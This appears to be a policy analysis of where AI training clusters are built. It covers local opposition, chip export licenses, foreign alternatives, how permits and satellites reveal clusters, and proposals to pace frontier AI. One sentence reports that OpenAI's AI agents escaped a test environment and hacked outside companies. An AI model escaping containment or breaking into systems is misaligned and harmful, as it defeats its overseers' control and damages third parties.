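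The best-documented cases have little to do with which party runs the state. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but it has since enlarged its plans in Mount Pleasant, in the same county. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers after work had started on a small Stargate site there. OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and sent the capacity to other locations, but Microsoft took over the land next door to build 900 megawatts, so the state lost no planned capacity.

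Most of the sites in the first table also predate the backlash. Developers chose them between 2022 and early 2025, while most local restrictions date from 2026. That May, the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Data center site selection strategy update* (2026) told clients that legislation, policy and community action now shape the choice of site as much as access to power. The firm sells advice on these matters, but its claim is consistent with the dates of the restrictions.

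From January 2027, Democrats will govern Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Wisconsin, four of the seven states in the table, which will allow a better test of whether party control affects construction. Meta and Microsoft plan to add about 2.2 gigawatts of IT power at New Albany, Ohio, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, by the end of 2028. Both companies already have the land and a working site, so a slowdown there that power supply couldn't explain would be stronger evidence of a party effect than the location of any site so far.

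## Competition between countries for training clusters

A company that can't build in one American county has so far usually built in another. Critics of restrictions warn that the cluster could go to another country instead, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI. Moving a restricted activity to a place without the restriction is called leakage. Whether clusters move abroad depends on whether other countries can offer the power, chips, money and government approval that a large cluster needs at the same time. It is hard to get all four quickly outside the United States.

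The table lists one of the largest AI sites in each of seven places. Epoch AI estimated the power figures for the first five. Ireland is missing because its large sites are mostly cloud campuses around Dublin, with no known training cluster of this size.

| Place | Site | IT power now (MW) | Planned (MW) | Power source | What most limits speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 | 1,000 | Gas, solar and nuclear | US chip licenses |
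| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 473 | 473 | Grid, with renewable contracts | US chip licenses, since November 2026 |
| China | Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 351 | Grid (coal, wind and solar) | US export controls |
| European Union | Sines, Portugal | 33 | 233 | Grid, with renewable contracts | Grid connection |
| Norway | Narvik | 0 | 92 | Hydropower | Grid connection |
| United Kingdom | Loughton, near London | 0 | 50 | Grid | Grid connection |
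| Canada | QScale, Lévis, Quebec | Not published | 142 | Hydropower | Provincial limits on large loads |

### The Gulf states

In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. A consortium led by G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the state, is building it with American partners. Workers began clearing land that June. In December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the first two buildings, totaling 200 megawatts, were complete and entering commissioning, the tests that come before operation. After 18 months, the campus had no chips running, while Abilene and New Carlisle each opened their first building in 16 months. The same developer's 100-megawatt site in Ajman is also about to be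 delivered, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026), but it is more than a year late.

Chip export limits could delay the last 800 megawatts of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE project. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, reported export agreements allow the project about 100,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, roughly what the first 200 megawatts will hold. Even with NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, which use more power each, the other 800 megawatts would need at least 200,000 chips, or two more years' worth. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028. To meet it, G42 would need the third year's chips almost as soon as that year began, unless the US raised the limit.

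Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the five-gigawatt campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. In the United States, the same campus would need less than 1% of generating capacity.

War has made the region riskier for builders. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. By September the UAE government was quietly revising its plans for the campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain still plans more than six gigawatts. It was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). At $30 billion per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost about $180 billion.

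In return for the chips, the UAE promised in the 2025 agreement to finance or build data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

### Who needs a chip license

The United States has required licenses for advanced chips going to the Gulf since 2023 but did not require them for Malaysia, which probably helps explain why Malaysia has the largest known AI site outside the United States. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, the site has the computing power of 584,000 H100s, a 2022 NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a common unit.

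That changed on November 19, 2026, when a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by a law firm, describes its two main changes for data centers:

- A data center anywhere that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent needs a license for its advanced chips.
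- Advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil need a license, unless the buyer or user is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.

According to the agency's statement (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from using remote access to get around limits on chip exports. It therefore closes off a route for Chinese companies but leaves it mostly open to American ones. An American developer that gave up on building in Ohio could still send chips to its own building in Johor, as long as the exporter reported the shipment. Shipments to most of Europe, Canada and Australia need no license.

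### China

China can add power far faster than the United States. It built about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, although more than 80% of the Chinese total was wind and solar. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centers of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts. The United States will have 56 by the end of 2026, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14. The paper also reports that Chinese builders can finish 100 megawatts of data center capacity in 12 months.

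Counting data centers gives a misleading picture. Euronews (2026) lists 449 in China, fewer than in Germany (529) or the United Kingdom (523). Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 in China, so Euronews's count probably misses many.

China's Eastern Data, Western Compute program steers new computing to western regions where electricity is cheaper. Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. One is a site of roughly a gigawatt for the AI developer DeepSeek, and part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

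Local consent is less of an obstacle in China than in the United States. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for Huawei's data centers. Even so, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it took 20 months to go from land clearing to the first operating building, longer than at Abilene, Texas.

Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model in November 2026. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. The estimate is uncertain, but even the top of its range, 141,000 H100s, would be only 13%. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 1.1 million H100s to almost 1.5 million, which lowers the 7% to 5.5%.

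The gap exists because Colossus 2 has about seven times as much IT power and because NVIDIA's more efficient chips give it 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100s) | H100s per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

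Zhangbei draws as much power as Horinger but does less than half the computing. It uses the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export limits. The figures for Zhangbei come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data.

To match Colossus 2 with its current chips, Horinger would need about 3,100 megawatts, which China could probably supply. It would also need nearly two million Ascend 910Cs, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, less than half that number.

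### Europe and Canada

A company building in Europe can buy the chips but may wait years for power. The law firm Slaughter and May compared France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom and found that access to power was the greatest constraint in all seven.

The EU's emissions law costs a cluster much less than delay does. Power plants must buy an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. At €75 a ton, a gigawatt cluster powered by efficient gas plants would pay about €200 million a year for its 2.7 million tons, around 2% of what it could earn by renting out its computing power.

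Closed coal plants in Portugal and Germany have left industrial land that data centers can use. At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, a data center campus took over land and a seawater intake from a closed coal plant, according to Construction Digital's *Start Campus*. The campus has 33 megawatts running for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* projects 233 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027, and the developer plans 1.2 gigawatts by 2030. In Germany, the retail group Schwarz is building a 200-megawatt data center on the site of a former coal plant at Lübbenau.

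The European Union wants to subsidize "gigafactories", its name for very large AI clusters. The news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the EU plans seven, for about €30 billion. At the price per gigawatt that Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi, that would buy about 0.9 gigawatts of IT power, so all seven together would be smaller than Colossus 2 is now. A lack of suitable customers may be a bigger problem than money. The Berlin technology policy think tank interface argues that a cluster of this type needs a frontier developer as its main customer, and that Europe has too few.

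According to Slaughter and May's *Power and Place*, German law requires a buyer from outside the EU to notify the government before acquiring 10% of the votes in a data center above 3.5 megawatts. A company that builds its own site can usually avoid this requirement because it applies to purchases.

The Nordic countries offer cheap, low-carbon power. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, expects to pay 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour near Narvik, in northern Norway, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*. Saving five cents per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $400 million a year to a gigawatt cluster, which earns more than that in two weeks. Power is cheap in the region partly because weak transmission lines make it hard to send south, as ITPro explains. Those lines also limit how much power a cluster can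 draw from farther away. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that the largest Norwegian site already running has 42 megawatts.

Canada has hydropower, similar laws and no chip license requirement, so it looks like the easiest place for an American company to move to, but its provinces ration electricity. Quebec requires a minister's approval for any new load above five megawatts. British Columbia planned to offer AI data centers 300 megawatts every two years. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator capped new large loads at 1,200 megawatts in total through 2028, less than Colossus 2 alone would use once cooling is included. A developer that builds its own gas plant in Alberta can go beyond the cap, though it would have to wait for turbines, as other developers do.

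Ireland has become strict about new data centers now that they use a large share of its power, about 22% in 2024. In December 2025, its regulator decided that new data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and eventually meet 80% of their yearly use with new Irish renewable power. Democrats in Illinois have been trying to pass similar rules.

### Climate politics abroad

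Political parties in other rich countries also fight over climate targets, but there is little sign so far that these fights have changed where a large cluster is built.

In the United Kingdom, the Labour government wants at least 95% of electricity generation to be clean by 2030. The Conservatives have promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, the 2008 law behind Britain's emissions targets, and Reform UK wants to abandon net zero. Both opposition parties blame climate policy for high electricity prices, while Labour blames gas, which usually sets the market price. If a gigawatt cluster paid 15 cents more per kilowatt-hour in Britain than in Texas, it would spend about $1.2 billion more a year, a tenth or more of its rental revenue.

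The British government has tried to use its climate policy to attract data centers. It offered data centers in designated zones in Scotland an electricity discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour from 2027, because Scottish wind farms often produce more than the lines to England can carry. The discount could shift sites north within Britain, but it is doubtful that it will bring any to Britain. According to Baxtel's *Nscale*, Microsoft has pulled out of Nscale's 50-megawatt Loughton site, which was meant to hold the country's largest AI supercomputer.

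Germany's Greens want to phase out coal early. The conservative-led government that took office in 2025 wants more gas plants, and the far-right AfD opposes the whole energy transition. The law that most directly affects data centers passed in 2023, when the Greens were in government. It sets efficiency limits and requires data centers to use renewable power and new sites to reuse some of their waste heat. The current coalition agreed to cut the law back to what the EU requires. That would make building cheaper but not shorten the queue for a grid connection.

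Among national climate disputes, Canada's is the closest to changing where a cluster can be built. Federal rules due in 2035 would have restricted gas plants without carbon capture, and Alberta's conservative government fought them while it courted gas-powered data centers. In November 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney, a Liberal, agreed to suspend the rules in Alberta. Developers there have announced campuses of several gigawatts, but these may not be built.

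Australia's Labor government wants 82% renewable electricity by 2030, and the opposition Liberals dropped their support for net zero in November 2025. The country's AI sites are still small. The company Firmus is thought to have opened one in Melbourne in August 2026 with a capacity of 41 megawatts.

Within Europe, clean power seems to attract clusters more than climate rules deter them. The French developer Mistral committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden because electricity there is cheap and mostly low-carbon, according to interface. Since Sweden offers both, the choice doesn't show whether price or carbon mattered more.

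### Where a refused cluster would go

If an American county refuses a one-gigawatt cluster in 2027, the developer will most likely build in another county or state. Other states are often willing, and the developer can keep its existing chips, lenders and customers.

Developers that moved abroad would have to solve several problems again. Building in the Gulf requires a chip license, and developers already there are waiting for theirs. Building in Europe or Canada doesn't, but no site outside the United States yet has half a gigawatt running, and foreign sites don't open faster than American ones. In Johor, the first two buildings took 19 months, and the site took 40 months to reach 473 megawatts. Nscale began preparing the ground near Narvik in July 2023, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the first buildings to open until the end of 2026.

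A developer must also protect its model weights, the numbers that training produces. They fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who copies them has the model. At a site abroad, another government or staff the developer didn't vet could gain access to them. Serving customers from abroad carries the same risk, because the weights have to be on the machines that run the model. Some security terms are negotiable. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

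Financing also favors the United States, because lenders want developers to have long contracts with customers that can pay, and most such customers are American. While Nscale was losing Microsoft as a customer at Loughton, it was negotiating to sell Anthropic about $45 billion of computing capacity from a single building in West Virginia. The $45 billion would be revenue over several years, not a construction budget, but it is more than the EU plans to spend on all seven gigafactories.

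If the developer can't quickly find another site, the cluster is finished late, and the lost revenue outweighs almost any saving on power. Some projects would never be built, mostly those that never had a tenant or a power supply.

Singapore is one good example of leakage between countries. It stopped approving new data centers from 2019 until early 2022, and builders went to Johor, across a narrow strait in Malaysia, where the largest known AI site outside the United States now stands. Johor already had cheap land, so the ban can't explain all of the growth. Fortune (2025) reports that Malaysia's water regulator has warned of widespread shortages within five years, and that cooling takes more energy near the equator. DayOne has since signed contracts for more than a gigawatt of renewable power in Malaysia and about 450 megawatts of grid capacity on the Indonesian island of Batam, according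 to Converge Digest, so the build-out is spreading to a third country.

Singapore is a poor model for a refusal by one American county or state, because a company turned away in Michigan can try 49 other states, while one turned away in Singapore had to look abroad. A national moratorium would be much more like Singapore's, which is presumably why the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also ban chip exports to countries without similar rules. Even without the export ban, foreign sites could absorb only a small part of what the United States would stop building. Anthropic forecast a need for 50 gigawatts by 2028, and the foreign sites in the table would total about 2.3 gigawatts at their planned sizes, including Horinger, which no American developer would use.

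### Do US limits help China?

OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that the United States faced an "electron gap", and cited China's 429 gigawatts of new capacity. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said a few weeks later that China would win the AI race, partly because its energy is cheaper and its rules are looser. Both companies gain from faster permits, and NVIDIA would also gain from selling more chips to China. But there is evidence for their concern. Meta's finished buildings in Louisiana are waiting for a gas plant, and DeepSeek may open part of its gigawatt site before the gas plant opens.

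The opposing view is that chips, not electricity, decide how much AI computing a country has. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as NVIDIA, and attributes most of the gap to export controls. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will make for it in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's output. Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips because the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese executives have also lowered expectations.

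NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in installed computing power is so large that refusing sites hardly changes it. If local opposition cut American construction by a tenth, and the chips meant for those sites sat unused, the lead would shrink from 25 times to about 22 times. But while chips are scarce, another buyer, probably also American, would take them.

Export policy could change the balance between the United States and China far more than any zoning vote. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China of NVIDIA's H200, an older chip that is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that favors keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would fill two sites the size of Colossus 2, and China has the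 electricity to run them. American limits on construction could indirectly help China, because NVIDIA would have a stronger case for selling chips abroad if its American customers ran out of places to plug them in.

The argument about power also gets stronger with time. Epoch AI expects the American advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, although NVIDIA should by then get more computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's next big design change, which stacks circuits in layers to make up for its older factories, won't reach its AI chips until 2030. A long-distance transmission line that American regulators approve now would open a few years after 2030.

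## What this means for governing AI through compute

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, limiting or setting conditions on access to computing power. Its best-known form is export controls on chips, but governments can also use electricity and building permits. Officials have so far used these against clusters because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Some politicians now want to use them because of the AI models trained there.

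The case for governing AI through computing power is that chips are easier to track and control than the data, algorithms and skilled people developers also need. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people change jobs. A frontier training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, in buildings that show up on satellite images. Each type of chip does a known number of calculations a second, so a regulator who can count the chips can estimate the largest model their owner could train. Very few companies can supply these chips. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over a few of these firms can decide who gets chips.

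Electricity is also easy to measure, but thousands of utilities, county boards and state agencies control access to it. Almost any of them can block a cluster locally, but none can set conditions that apply in other states. Regulating AI through power and permits would require either Congress to act or a lot of coordination among these bodies.

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and even fairly small clusters can matter for regulation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so if chips run at a third of that speed in practice, about 39,000 H100s could pass the threshold in 90 days. Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would need about 33 megawatts to do the same work, less than 3% of that site's IT power. The best models now take far more than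 10²⁶ calculations, but a company could train a model that the law covers at a site few people would notice.

### What permits, grid filings and satellites reveal

Nearly every large site needs backup power and so leaves a record in its air permit application, which lists the generators or turbines and their size. The 238 diesel generators planned for one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic could supply about 600 megawatts if each produces 2.5 megawatts, a common size. Some of them are probably spares, and a company can apply in stages, so this figure is closer to the size of one phase than of the finished site.

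A request for a grid connection gives a number of megawatts and a date, but it is a poor guide to what anyone will build, as the 474 gigawatts of requests in Texas show. A signed contract with a deposit is much better evidence.

Satellite images show whether work on a site has begun. They also show the cooling equipment, which has to remove almost as much heat as the site draws in electricity, so analysts can estimate the site's power from the equipment's size. Infrared cameras can show which buildings are warm and therefore running. Epoch AI can usually estimate a site's power fairly closely by combining these sources.

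Estimating a site's computing power from its electrical power adds a much larger error, because Colossus 2 gets about six times as much computing from each megawatt as Alibaba's Zhangbei site does. Someone who knew only that a site had 170 megawatts of IT power could put its computing power anywhere from 32,000 to 201,000 H100s. Chip sales and export records are better for narrowing that range than any records an electric utility holds.

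None of these records shows which model is being trained, or even which company is using the chips. The public learned that SpaceX's site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini partly because xAI's lawyers said so in a brief arguing to keep the turbines running.

### What on-site power and secrecy hide

A cluster that generates all its own power usually needs neither a grid connection nor a utility commission's approval, so the air permit is the main public record. Where xAI had no permit, outsiders had to count its turbines in aerial photographs.

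On-site gas generation could in principle reveal more about a cluster's activity than grid power does. Utilities generally keep a customer's hourly use confidential, but power plants in the federal Acid Rain Program report their emissions hourly, and the data are public. A simple gas turbine releases about 0.52 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so a plant that released 260 metric tons in an hour generated about 500 megawatt-hours. Over several weeks, such data might show whether a cluster was serving customers, who are mostly awake at the same times, or training at full power. Companies can fill the quiet hours with other work, which would make the two uses harder to distinguish.

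The EPA's July 2026 guidance exempts off-grid plants from that program. There is no sign that the agency considered how this change to pollution rules would affect AI monitoring. Environmental law created many of the records outsiders use to follow AI clusters, so loosening it makes the clusters harder to follow.

Developers also often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, and they apply through subsidiaries whose names residents don't recognize. State officials can require more disclosure, as Texas does for duplicate grid connection requests, but regulators often don't make that information public.

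The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill would make much more information about AI data centers public. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each one and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the information. The reports would cover energy use, heat output, water, noise, wages, cooling chemicals, financing and agreements with utilities. They would not have to include how many chips a site holds or what those chips are used to train.

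Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose nearly the reverse. They work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. They want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing power among uses, with an independent auditor checking the figures. They would then cap the share used for research to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. Cutting the research share from 64% to 19% would reduce that research by 70% but could leave the electric bill the same, so permits, meters and satellites would not reveal whether the company had complied.

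### Federal sites under two presidents

Governments can attach conditions to the use of power and land, as well as monitor it. Six days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for frontier data centers. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), set a target of full operation by the end of 2027. President Trump revoked it 190 days later in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which kept the idea of using federal land but dropped Biden's conditions.

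| Term | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | New clean generation, matched to the site's use hour by hour | No clean requirement; faster permits for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Who pays | The company pays for its power, transmission and environmental reviews | No such requirement; loans, grants and tax incentives for large projects |
| Security of model weights | Federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security | No requirement |
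| Model testing | An agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to evaluate risks | No requirement |
| Investors | The company reports them, and the government can exclude some on security grounds | No requirement |
| Training plans | The applicant describes the frontier training it proposes to do | No requirement |

Biden's order counted a gas plant as clean if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. No plant of the size a cluster needs was likely to do that by 2027, and new reactors could not have been built by then, so a company would have had to rely mainly on solar, wind and batteries. The order might well have failed to attract tenants on its own schedule.

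The sites the Trump administration has chosen would run mostly on gas. At Paducah, Kentucky, a former uranium enrichment plant, the investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the utility NextEra will build 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for it, and construction should finish in 2031. If the campus ran at 90% of capacity on power from efficient gas plants, it would emit about 4.8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease for a data center with 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, according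 to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) summarizes a news story that gives growing local opposition as one reason for using federal land. County boards usually have much less say over what is built on that land. But developers still need others to agree. At Paducah, for example, the state utility commission has to approve the power contract. A federal site can also fall through without any opposition. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Energy Department asked for proposals and then didn't take them up, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

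Trump probably did not revoke the security terms in Biden's order on federal sites only because they were attached to clean power terms. He revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, which had no clean power requirement, on his first day in office, but left the order on federal sites in force for another six months. The administration seems to have objected to both the security terms and the clean power terms.

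The new permitting law again makes data centers pay their transmission costs, and outside evaluators have returned on a voluntary basis. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI company chiefs signed, favors placing evaluators inside the companies. The clean power requirement has not returned at the federal level, and probably won't while a Republican is president. One change of party is weak evidence, but this pattern fits polling in which both parties worry about electricity bills and disagree about wind and solar.

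Anyone who wants security or testing terms to last therefore has good reason to write them separately from the energy terms and put them in a law or a signed lease. A president can easily cancel an executive order, but a lease also binds the next administration. The Energy Department did not ask for offers at Paducah until November 2025, so no tenant there signed Biden's terms. Signed leases will likewise make it harder for a future Democratic president to require clean power at Paducah once the gas plants are running.

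### The moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez followed in the House on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. The Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or with racks built for 20 kilowatts or more. NVIDIA's standard cabinet draws over 100 kilowatts, so every modern training cluster would qualify. From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met three conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

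1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and don't threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
3. New data centers don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

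The Commerce Department would also have to stop exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Because "comparable" refers to all three conditions, probably no country would qualify at first, including close allies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban would also stop American companies from moving the restricted clusters abroad.

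Only the first condition deals with what AI models can do, and it applies when a company releases a product. A model kept for internal research would need no approval, although many researchers consider such models the most dangerous because they can help build their successors. The moratorium itself is much broader than this condition. While it lasted, it would hold back everything that needs new chips, including clusters meant only to run models that have already passed every test.

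Axios' *Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill* notes that the moratorium could last for years because Congress is far from passing any AI law that the sponsors would call strong.

### Proposals to limit models instead of buildings

Many people inside the AI companies want a way to slow down that doesn't depend on construction. On July 28, 2026, they published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August, 1,324 employees of frontier companies had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now.

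A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The proposals since then differ mainly in what they would limit and who would enforce the limit.

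| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | When the limit eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Energy Department, and Commerce Department for exports | Congress meets all three conditions |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A government agency | The developer improves its safety and security |
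| OpenAI, November 2026 | How far AI may exceed human ability | Nobody named | Developers prove their safeguards |
| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | The share of computing power spent on capability research | Not settled; independent auditors check the figures | A more durable policy is ready |

Amodei wants a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how quickly AI can help improve AI, and pacing by capability. According to *AI*, a newsletter post for technology investors (Parekh, 2026), the government could block training runs as well as releases under this law. In September Amodei considered capping the computing power companies use for capability research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap would also have directly reduced demand for chips, which Parekh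 thinks matters to NVIDIA.

Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment.

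These limits have little to do with permits. A company could comply with Amodei's proposed law while building any number of gas-powered clusters, or violate it without constructing any new buildings. The limits and permits are connected only where a state attaches AI rules to its data center approvals. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would allow this. Governor Hochul's September requirements that New York data center operators report incidents are already a step in that direction.

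Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. The table supports this, since its last three rows use the same word but otherwise have little in common. Meanwhile, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lead sponsors of state frontier AI safety laws have asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

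### What a construction pause would slow

Existing sites would keep running. The seven American sites compared earlier, from Colossus 2 to Meta's site in Louisiana, have about 4.8 gigawatts of IT power today and are planned to reach 10.3. The moratorium bill forbids further construction, so it would freeze them at 47% of their planned size. A pause on new permits, like New York's, would let sites that already have approvals grow to full size, and its effect would appear only around 2028 or later.

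**Chip upgrades** raise computing power without using more electricity. By NVIDIA's own figures, a site that replaced its Blackwell chips with Rubin chips could do two to three times as much training, even allowing for Rubin's higher power draw. Local bans and New York's order mostly would not apply to this swap, because it needs no new building or generators. The moratorium bill probably would, because it covers upgrades and its definition of a data center includes server racks. A regulator would still have to decide whether replacing a failed chip with a better one counts as an upgrade.

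Better algorithms need no construction. They are commonly estimated to cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Training computing power is also growing fivefold a year, so effective computing power would grow about fifteenfold a year if both rates held.

If construction stopped for two years, better algorithms alone would give a company a ninefold gain, which normally takes about ten months, so the freeze would set it back about 14 months. If the company could also swap in new chips, it would gain 18- to 27-fold, and the freeze would set it back 9 to 11 months. Both estimates are crude. They ignore that researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, which probably makes them too low, and that shortages of power and chips would have slowed the fivefold growth anyway, which probably makes them too high.

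Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. The two-year freeze would cause a delay in the same range, but the cap wouldn't stop any construction. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough, and would use it to put a stronger policy in place.

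Training across several sites would also reduce the effect of a freeze. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin together have about 1,000 megawatts of IT power, nearly as much as Amazon's single site in Indiana. A company that could not build new sites would have a much stronger reason to link its distant ones.

A freeze would also leave the companies to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between customers and research. A company that feared its rivals would probably keep up its training and serve fewer customers, or charge them more. Larsen and Dean's cap instead favors serving customers, whose share of computing rises from 19% to 51% in their example.

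### Alliances between climate, consumer and AI safety groups

AI safety groups gain allies by joining the campaign against data centers, because more voters in TrueDot.ai's October survey worried mainly about bills than about harm from AI. Climate and consumer groups also benefit, because the safety argument reaches people who don't care about carbon or bills.

But the allies may not stay, because most of the opposition to local data centers doesn't seem to be about AI, as the Annenberg survey suggested. If utilities protected household bills and the sites ran quietly on clean power, many opponents could be content with a cluster that trained a dangerous model. The moratorium bill is meant to prevent this by requiring all three conditions together, so that no partner can settle early. But this also makes the pause very hard to end and gives opponents three reasons to vote against the bill.

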